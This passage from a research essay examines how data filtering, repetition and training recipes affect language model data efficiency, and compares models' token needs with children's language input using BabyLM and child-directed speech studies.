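where τ is the number of repeats that halves its strength. When they ranked the pairs by quality, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. After four passes, however, repeating the best tenth taught the model less than seeing the fourth-best for the first time. The law favoured keeping the top 10% for budgets below 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

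These numbers don't carry over to training on text alone. When a model trains on images and captions, it compares each caption with many pictures, so a larger pool provides disproportionately more comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal might come much later with a pool ten times as large.

### A worked example

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 billion tokens, a strict filter keeps the best 100 billion, and each token kept is worth three average tokens. Model size stays fixed, and repeated tokens lose value at the rate that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated. The table gives the value of each training run in billions of fresh, average tokens. The last column divides the number of unfiltered tokens needed for the same result by the number of filtered tokens used.

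| Training tokens (billions) | Passes over filtered text | Value, filtered | Value, unfiltered | Filter's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,330 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 4,150 | 2,870 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,790 | 7,770 | 0.5 |

The same filter, applied to the same text, triples data efficiency in the shortest run and halves it in the longest. The filtered and unfiltered corpora perform equally well at about 5,200 billion tokens, or 52 passes over the filtered text. In practice the filter might stop helping sooner, because repeating the text that many times can hurt performance.

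At a large enough budget, filtering does worse than not filtering because each discarded token still has some value, about 0.8 of an average token. If the discarded text were worthless, removing it would never hurt at any budget. The case against filtering in large runs therefore depends on whether models can learn anything from the discarded pages.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by looking for the lowest loss that training on each corpus could reach, however much compute it took. Many passes over all of Common Crawl would have taken too much compute, so they drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens and filtered them in the usual way, which preserved the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered corpora. They trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters for various lengths of time, adjusting the weight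 decay for each.

They compared five filters on the smallest sample:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| No excessive repetition within the page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

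The smallest model did better with any of the four looser filters than with unfiltered text, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text than with any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

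This is more surprising because Mohri and colleagues tested the models on fairly clean English, averaging the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. Almost three-quarters of the unfiltered sample had failed the English filter, yet including that text helped large models predict clean English.

They then added deliberately bad text to the sample. One kind consisted of random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. These strings hurt small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew. Adding a small amount, equal to 20% of the sample, even helped slightly.

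The other kind consisted of additional web pages with their words in random order. The 330-million-parameter models trained on these mixtures overtook the model trained on the plain sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The only exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

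The one lasting harm from shuffling was that the mixtures lost their advantage on the first token of a document, where the model cannot know whether the text will be in order. This fits the explanation Mohri and colleagues propose, that a large enough model can learn good and bad text separately if it can tell them apart. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model, showing that it can fit several tasks with distinct inputs perfectly well when it has enough capacity, but that the tasks interfere when it has too little.

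On this account, the dangerous pages are those that look normal but contain errors, such as a wrong capital for France. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model classify them. In the four subjects they report, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. This small check suggests that a filter for factual errors would have little to remove in those subjects.

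### The projection to 10³⁰ FLOP

For larger samples, Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. These are the approximate points at which unfiltered text took the lead in a billion-parameter model:

| Sample (tokens) | Passes over unfiltered text | Training tokens | Passes over RefinedWeb text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion | 8 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 23 |
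| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 77 |

When the sample was 15 times as large, it took about 150 times as much training for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data, so whether unfiltered text takes the lead depends on the model growing along with the sample.

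To estimate the compute at which unfiltered text would outperform filtered text on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers extended the trend in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times their 2025 figure for the largest training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

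The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. By the formula C = 6ND, the two assumptions describe very different training runs:

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The billion-parameter model's crossing on the largest sample took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the projection extends to more than a billion times that much compute. Each trend line has at most one point per model size, and some of those points are extrapolations. A straight line can fit so few points almost perfectly and still be far off when extended that far. The projection also doesn't cover filters looser than RefinedWeb, which might still beat unfiltered text at 10³⁰ FLOP.

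### Does the result hold on benchmarks and larger corpora?

Developers mostly choose filters for their effect on benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues also report scores on three easy benchmarks, ARC-Easy, PIQA and SIQA. The trends in these scores were roughly the same as the trends in loss, but much noisier.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides better benchmark evidence for the general direction. The Apple team measured how the best share of text to keep changes with computation C. This share grew as C^0.25 for one web corpus, Nemotron-CC, and as C^0.14 for their version of RefinedWeb. At 10²³ FLOP, the formulas give a best share of the top 30% for Nemotron-CC and the top 10% for the RefinedWeb version.

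If these trends continued, the best share of data to keep would reach 100% at about 10²⁵ FLOP for Nemotron-CC but only at about 10³⁰ FLOP for RefinedWeb, so any date for the end of filtering is very uncertain. The RefinedWeb figure happens to match the projection by Mohri and colleagues, but it applies to text that simple rules have already cleaned.

A more serious concern is how often the filtered text had to be repeated. After 11 billion training tokens on the smallest sample, a model has made about 126 passes over the RefinedWeb text and almost 800 over the 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb filter had left. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Extreme scarcity of filtered text therefore doesn't fully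 explain the result, but the experiment's conditions are still those of a future in which computation is far more plentiful than text.

All these models were also dense, meaning that every parameter processes every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes repetition more harmful, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026). At 80 million active parameters, dense models could be trained with text repeated about eight times with little damage, while mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at four. By 32 passes, the mixture-of-experts models had lost their usual advantage over dense models. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the damage.

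Jha and colleagues also found that one pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline text, even in models this small. They think a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both. If so, developers of large models should loosen their filters gradually, well before it makes sense to remove them.

### Repeating the best text

Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence for keeping filters strict as budgets grow. DCLM-Baseline contains roughly the top 10% of RefinedWeb's documents, so they compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with a single pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text. The repeated data gave higher average scores on 22 tasks at every budget they tried, but only after they changed the training recipe.

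The change was to increase weight decay, which also helped Kim and colleagues with repeated text. These are the scores of models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, counting repeats:

| Passes | Normal weight decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

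Doubling weight decay slightly hurt performance with one pass over the data but added 3.4 points with ten passes. The value of a strictly filtered corpus therefore depends on the training settings, and more so as text becomes scarcer. A trend study that credits the whole gain to the corpus would overlook the part that required a change in training.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a German study, supports the same conclusion. Models trained repeatedly on a selection of information-rich pages performed much better than models trained on fresh random text, even beyond four passes. Doubling the training on the selected pages from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens helped a billion-parameter model more than twice as much as one with 350 million parameters. So the benefit of selected text doesn't always shrink as models get larger.

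These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, because ten passes is well short of the point where filtering does worse in the worked example, and Fang and colleagues gave the looser corpus only one pass. They expect that if text were much scarcer than computation, repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

A developer can also repeat better pages more often than worse ones. When Fang and colleagues had only about twice as much text as they needed, their best method did this, using up to five copies of a page, and scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for taking just the best pages. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the method avoids treating every page above a threshold as equally good.

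### A constant shift or a change of slope

In the cases so far, the filter's advantage has changed with scale because text ran short, but it could also change when fresh text is unlimited. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, filtering that makes every token worth q times as much lowers B and leaves β unchanged, so it saves the same proportion of tokens at every scale. If filtering changes β, the saving depends on scale. For example, if it raised β from 0.30 to 0.33, q would grow by about 26% with every tenfold increase in training tokens.

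Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked for such changes in 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 filtered and nine partly or wholly rewritten by a language model. They trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters, each for a single pass over its data, so repeated passes did not affect the results.

They found that curation changed both the coefficients, A and B, and the exponents. Among the filtered corpora, B and β rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A corpus with a better slope therefore tended to start from a worse position, which may help explain why the curves of different corpora often cross, both here and in the experiments by Magnusson and colleagues.

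The size of these effects is much less certain. According to the fits, removing exact duplicates, which made up 17% of the text, cut the computation needed by a factor of 100. But Penedo and colleagues hardly improved their models by removing duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots. In the fits, the unavoidable loss also fell from 0.50 to 0.05 after the removal. A loss of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model could typically give the correct next token a probability of 95%, which is hard to believe of ordinary English.

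Ardalani and colleagues found that the standard formula gave an implausibly low unavoidable loss, below 0.1, for 59% of their combinations of training and test text. They reduced this share to 3.3% by adding a penalty that kept the value near a theoretical estimate, and the filters still differed in slope and starting position. This is fairly good evidence that curation changes the slope, but it is not good evidence of a hundredfold saving.

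A change in slope also affects the conversion from computation to tokens. At the scale of today's large models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between corpora by a factor of up to 182. If that figure were correct, the square-root rule could misstate the token saving by a factor of about 13. But the figure comes from the same unstable fits, so the true error is probably smaller.

### What this means for measured trends

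The share of progress that came from data depends on the scale at which it is measured. Patel and Han's multipliers of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes describe training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some recipe gains grow with scale. If, to take invented figures, the recipe multiplier rose to 10 at a much larger scale and the data multiplier fell to 4, data's share of their product, on a logarithmic scale, would drop from 66% to 38%. A corpus with a better scaling slope could instead raise data's share. No published experiment has tested combinations of recipes and corpora at a scale that would settle the question.

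Even so, filtering probably accounts for much of the past gains. Between 2019 and 2025, open developers had far more raw text than they needed, so they could filter more strictly without much repetition. A training run of 15 trillion tokens that makes four passes over its data needs 3.75 trillion distinct tokens, so its developer can discard 98% of a 240-trillion-token pool. With 150 trillion training tokens, the developer can discard at most 84%. A run of 1,000 trillion would need 250 trillion distinct tokens, slightly more than the whole pool.

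The maximum gain from filtering shrinks as training runs grow, because even a perfect ranking of pages is of little use to a developer who needs nearly all of them. At that point, further gains from data would have to come from new or rewritten text, although training recipes that tolerate more repetition could keep strict filters useful for longer.

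## What the distinction means for comparisons with human learners

People learn their first language from far fewer words than a current language model reads. The number of tokens that models need has fallen, but the more of that fall came from better text, the less it counts as models catching up with people.

### How many words people hear and read

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears from birth to adolescence, so researchers extrapolate from samples. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, cite two studies. The older study found that American children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, and the other, from 2017, found 2 to 7 million. Both count all speech around a child, including speech between other people.

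Three later papers give totals by age: Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*; Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*; and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

| Age | Words heard or read | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 to 60 million | Frank |
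| 5 | about 50 million | Bazin and colleagues |
| 12 | 24 to 84 million | Warstadt and colleagues |
| 20 | 30 to 400 million | Frank |

The highest figure includes reading. Frank assumes two or three books a week for much of 10 to 15 years, which adds about 10 million words a year.

Writers often convert a model's training text into years of human listening. Warstadt and Bowman put GPT-3's 200 billion words at 20,000 years, which assumes about 10 million words a year. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT. A slower assumed rate of listening could explain the difference, since 200 billion words would take 92,000 years to hear at 2.2 million a year.

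Training sets have grown much larger since GPT-3. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts the training sets of many current models at 1 to 10 trillion words. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 10.6 trillion words at the word-to-token ratio of Kaplan and colleagues' corpus. That is about 126,000 times the upper estimate for a 12-year-old and 26,000 times Frank's upper estimate for a well-read 20-year-old.

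None of these ratios measures data efficiency, which requires comparing how much data learners need to reach the same level of performance. Llama 3 was trained on text about medicine, law and programming, and no 12-year-old could match it on those subjects. Its developers also kept training it long after it could write fluent English. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help.

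The gap looks much smaller when the test is grammar. BLiMP, a standard test, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Warstadt and Bowman report that a model trained on 30 billion words, 300 times a child's input, came within two points of human accuracy or exceeded it in 6 of the test's 12 areas of grammar. Similar models trained on 100 million words, the same amount as a child, did so in at most two.

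### Why a better corpus may leave the gap unchanged

The case against counting curation as progress towards human-like learning is that a better corpus can raise a model's score without any change to the training recipe. If researchers used the same recipe to train a model on the words that a child hears, they would get the same results as before the corpus was improved.

The invented example below counts each token as a word for simplicity. A person passes a test after hearing 100 million words. To pass it, a model at first needs either 1 trillion words of web text or 20 billion words of transcribed speech like what the person heard. Developers then find either a better filter for web text or a better recipe.

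| | At first | With a better filter | With a better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tokens the model needs | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Apparent gap with the person | 10,000× | 1,000× | 1,000× |
| Words of child-like input it needs | 20 billion | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| Gap on matched input | 200× | 200× | 20× |

The apparent gap shrinks tenfold in both cases, so they look the same on a chart of web tokens. Only the recipe reduces the gap on matched input, and the figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the recipe helps as much with children's speech as with web pages.

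Patel and Han's measurements give an idea of the real proportions. By the square-root rule, their joint gain of about 15-fold in computation corresponds to about 3.9 times fewer tokens, and the recipes' Shapley share of 2.2-fold corresponds to 1.5 times fewer. In the example, these reductions would shrink the apparent gap from 10,000 to about 2,600 and the gap on matched input from 200 to about 135.

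### People also receive selected input

One objection is that raw web text is an unfair starting point for the model. Adults simplify their speech for children, schools choose textbooks, and people decide which conversations to follow. Unlike a child in an English-speaking home, a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl has to learn English from a collection in which almost three-quarters of the pages are in other languages. Schools also give pupils practice questions before exams, and a filter that favours questions and answers does much the same for a model.

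This objection is a good reason to doubt the 10,000 in the example. Some filtering only removes a handicap that no child has, such as spam, and counting spam in the machine's training data exaggerates the difference between the two learners. If the starting figure was too high, part of its later fall was a correction to the measurement. The objection changes the estimated size of the gap, but it doesn't show that better filtering makes the machine a better learner.

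The human figures also include some unselected input. They count overheard speech whether or not the child paid attention to it, so they are closer to a count of tokens before filtering than after. A strict comparison would therefore count all 63 tokens examined for each one kept in DCLM-Baseline. That seems too strict, since much of the discarded text was duplicated or in foreign languages, but the published comparisons undercount by including only the text that was kept.

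Children also don't seem to need especially rich input. Frank's lower estimate of how much language a five-year-old has heard is a tenth of his upper one, and he points out that children who hear much less language can still learn the rules of a new board game. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane children, who live in a farming and foraging community and heard very little speech directed at them.

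### When only the number of tokens matters

A developer may reasonably not care whether a model learns as a child does. If a better corpus cuts the number of tokens needed tenfold, training costs less, just as it would if a better optimizer had produced the same cut. Forecasts of training costs should therefore include gains from data curation.

Better filters do not help where there is little text to select from. BabyBabelLM is a collection of text suitable for modelling how children learn, in more than 45 languages. Bazin and colleagues report that the languages with the least available data have 1 million words each. A filter that kept a tenth of such a corpus would leave 100,000 words. A company that wants a model to learn from its own small archive has the same problem. Better text in other languages or from other companies may still produce a better starting model, but how much that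 model learns from the small corpus then depends on the training recipe.

### Learners that choose their own text

The distinction between training recipe and corpus is partly a convention. When an engineer filters the data before training, the gain is credited to the corpus. If the model ran the same filter during training, choosing what to read next based on what it had already learned, that choice would be part of the training recipe. People do something like this when they skip a dull chapter or ask a question.

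Some training methods for small models already select what the model practises. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry on language tasks in the 10-million-word track trained a model to fill in hidden words, concentrating on those it found hard to predict. Its average score was 58.3, against 57.3 for the best baseline. The gain is small, but the method needs no text beyond the 10 million words.

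FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on grades from Llama 3 70B, which was trained on far more text than a person reads. The filter also keeps only about one token in 11.5, so a learner that chose 100 million words this way would have to look through about 1.15 billion, almost three times Frank's upper estimate for a 20-year-old. To credit this selection to the learner, researchers would have to count both the text it looked through and the text from which it learned what to look for.

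This reply shows that curation could become part of learning, but it doesn't make past gains from curation count as learning. Researchers would also have to test a learner that selects its own data the same way as any other, by giving it a child's input and seeing whether it needed fewer words than before.

### The BabyLM challenges

The closest to such a test is BabyLM, an annual contest to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller limit is roughly the number of words a child hears in the first two to five years, and the larger is a rounded-up estimate of the number heard by age 12.

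In 2023, all entrants in the two main tracks had to use the organisers' corpus. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant for children or suitable for them. Because the corpus was fixed, better scores had to come from the recipe. The next year, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, reported on a contest that let entrants assemble their own corpora within the word limits. These are the main BLiMP results from the two years:

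| Learner | Words in the corpus | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 baseline (OPT-125M) | 10 million | 63% |
| 2023 winner (ELC-BERT) | 10 million | 80% |
| 2024 winner (GPT-BERT) | 10 million | 81.2% |
| 2023 baseline (OPT-125M) | 100 million | 75% |
| 2023 winner (ELC-BERT) | 100 million | 85% |
| 2024 winner (GPT-BERT) | 100 million | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | about 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% |

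On a corpus chosen to resemble a child's input, the winning recipe in 2023 did better with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million. The better recipe therefore needed less than a tenth of the distinct text to match the baseline on this test. With 100 million words, the winner also scored slightly higher than Llama 2, which was trained on about 20,000 times as much text.

However, the winning model made over 2,000 passes over the smaller corpus and over 450 over the larger one, or about 20 billion and 44 billion words in total. The baseline made 20 passes. The organisers allowed repetition partly because people replay memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a good deal about how children learn and that the organisers didn't justify it.

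The data saving remained when the 2025 contest limited models to ten passes. GPT-BERT, which the organisers now used as a baseline, scored up to 57.3 on language tasks after ten passes over 10 million words, while an ordinary GPT-2 scored 55.4 after ten passes over 100 million. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps. A version trained mostly to predict the next word, and tested that way too, scored 56.1, so the advantage doesn't depend on seeing the words on both sides of a gap. The margins are small, and the organisers trained GPT-2 as a deliberately simple baseline, so a well-tuned GPT-2 might have reduced the saving.

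#### Recipe or choice of text

The best results came mainly from changes to the architecture and the training objective. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT both build on a design that combines several improvements to the transformer. Charpentier and colleagues also found in 2025 that new objectives and architectures worked best. No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the GPT-BERT baselines that year.

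Choosing text helped too once the rules allowed it. Hu and colleagues fitted a regression to the 2024 scores, with these estimated effects in points:

| Approach | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| Creating a new dataset | +4.8 |
| Changing the training objective | +4.5 |
| Changing the architecture | +3.5 |
| Ordering the text (curriculum learning) | −3.6 |
| Building in linguistic assumptions | −7.3 |

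These estimates are rough, because there were only 64 models, the teams chose their own approaches, and the regression ignored interactions. The effect of ordering also fell just short of statistical significance. But the result for new datasets is a reason to be cautious about later BabyLM scores, which no longer isolate the effect of the training recipe once entrants can choose their text.

Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT's 2024 entry was trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. One large model had helped to select FineWeb-Edu and another had written Cosmopedia, so the 100-million-word limit did not count the much larger amount of text those models had learned from. Hu and colleagues cite the entry as an example of adding text suited to particular tests. Even so, it scored only about one point higher on BLiMP than the 2023 winner, which used the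 fixed corpus.

Putting easy text first was the most popular idea in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams tried it, but it mostly failed. Bazin and colleagues conclude that orders chosen by hand don't help consistently. Orders that depend on the model's own predictions affect learning substantially, although they may not resemble anything a child does.

The 2026 contest still lets entrants build their own corpora, according to the BabyLM website, and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe an entry that was first in this track when they submitted it. They had a large language model summarise and translate the English text, used a bigger model and replaced word fragments with single characters. Together these changes raised the score 11 points above the baseline, a gain that combines the effects of a better corpus and a better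 recipe, as historical trends do.

#### How close the scores are to human ability

An individual person agrees with BLiMP's answers about 88.6% of the time, 2.5 points above GPT-BERT. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the combined judgement of 20 people, at 96%, may be a better standard. GPT-BERT is about 10 points below that standard.

The gap between models and human learners is wider on harder material. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of the constructions that linguists cite as hardest to learn from a child's input. Models trained on up to 100 million words did hardly better than guessing on questions formed from statements. In 2024, the best score on a test of basic world knowledge was 58.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

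For some abilities, the size of the gap is unknown because no model reaches the human level with anything like human input. For example, a child can learn a new game from an explanation. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models by giving them instructions in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from one. They cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

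A model's failure is weaker evidence than its success because the inputs match only in the number of words. A child hears tone of voice, sees what people are talking about and gets answers, while the model gets spelling, punctuation and spaces between words. Warstadt and Bowman report that the best model trained on sound scored 58% on a spoken version of BLiMP, compared with over 79% for models trained on 100 million written words. If researchers also matched the form of the input, the measured gap could be larger.

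Attempts to supply what the text lacks have not helped much so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) notes that no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned from a teacher model beat those trained on text alone. Entrants may not have found good methods yet, especially since few have tried. The pictures were mostly captioned photographs, which are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings.

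### Speech to children as training text

Children might learn quickly because adults speak to them in an especially instructive way. If so, much of the gap between children and language models would come from a difference in data. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this by training the same two models on five corpora of about 29 million words each.

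One corpus was CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and the people looking after them. TinyDialogues consisted of conversations written by GPT-4 to resemble those of children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The others were Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and a sample of the BabyLM mixture. Feng and colleagues measured grammar with Zorro, a test like BLiMP that uses words familiar to children:

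| Corpus | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 58.4% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% |

Real speech to children gave no advantage on grammar. It was also the worst corpus for teaching either model which words have similar meanings.

Training on the conversations in the order children hear them didn't help either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% when trained on CHILDES from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6% in the reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the lines within each conversation lowered GPT-2's grammar score by about a point and RoBERTa's by 2.4 points.

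Feng and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that children have a better way of learning, not better data. This is convincing for the words alone, because the same words that are enough for a child aren't especially good for GPT-2. That weakens the claim that machines lag because people get better text. But the experiment can't separate the child's way of learning from everything that a transcript leaves out. CHILDES is also a poor sample of what a 12-year-old has heard, because about 90% of it comes from conversations with children aged 2 to 5 and it contains transcription errors.

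Later studies mostly agree about grammar. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on CHILDES usually did worse than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across studies and cited one in which a corpus of mostly speech did better than Wikipedia.

Training on speech seems to help models learn the meanings of verbs. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) removed information about sentence structure from the training text and measured how much this harmed verb learning. The harm was smaller for models trained on speech than for those trained on writing, whether the speech was addressed to children or to adults. The benefit may therefore come from spoken language in general.

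Researchers can now also train models on what individual children hear. The BabyView project recorded about 1,500 hours of family life with cameras worn by children. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes transcripts from individual families, each containing between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens. The transcripts from English-speaking families total about 2.8 million tokens, which is less than many children hear in a year, so the paper also uses up to 200 million words of synthetic dialogue to study larger amounts.

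The models in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* predicted speech from the home they were trained on much better than speech from other homes, largely because families use different words. With the total amount of text fixed, training on transcripts from more children clearly improved prediction of speech from all the homes together, but the effect on grammar was less clear. Resemblance between training and test text therefore affects small models trained on children's transcripts as well as large models trained on web text, so a fair comparison with a child also has to match the test to the input.

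### Carrying a past trend forward

A forecast of when machines will need no more data than people should extrapolate only the part of the trend that came from better training recipes. Selecting better web pages doesn't reduce the number of words a model would need if it learned from the language a child receives, and the gains from selecting within a fixed pool must eventually run out. Gains from machine-written text should count only if the forecast also includes the text used to train the model that wrote it.

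The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the gap on matched input is 1,000-fold, and Patel and Han's yearly rates continue unchanged after conversion to tokens by the square-root rule:

| Part of the trend carried forward | Fall in tokens needed per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe and corpus together | 1.25× | 31 |
| Recipe, largest estimate | 1.12× | 63 |
| Recipe, Shapley share | 1.07× | 105 |
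| Recipe, smallest estimate | 1.02× | 370 |

The dates are not very reliable, because the 1,000 is invented and the rates come from small training runs in years when developers had plenty of text and little reason to use it efficiently. Contestants in the NanoGPT slowrun, who were trying to use data efficiently, reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency within about a month. They trained on 100 million tokens, about as much language as a 12-year-old has heard. If developers made data efficiency a priority, recipes could improve much faster than they did between 2019 and 2025. However, the slowrun's gain came largely from repeating data and averaging many models, and developers can get that gain only once.

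Carrying the recipe part forward also assumes that recipes work as well on a child's input as on web text. This may not hold, because a recipe's advantage on one kind of text can disappear on another. Feng and colleagues found that replacing RoBERTa with GPT-2 raised the grammar score by about 20 points on CHILDES but did not raise it on TinyDialogues, although both corpora consist of conversations with children.

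Researchers could measure the relevant rate directly. They would train a model with each of the 2019 to 2025 recipes that Patel and Han used, keeping to BabyLM's original corpus and the same limit on passes, and find how many words each recipe needs to reach the same score. The corpus is public, and the models are small enough to take little compute to train.
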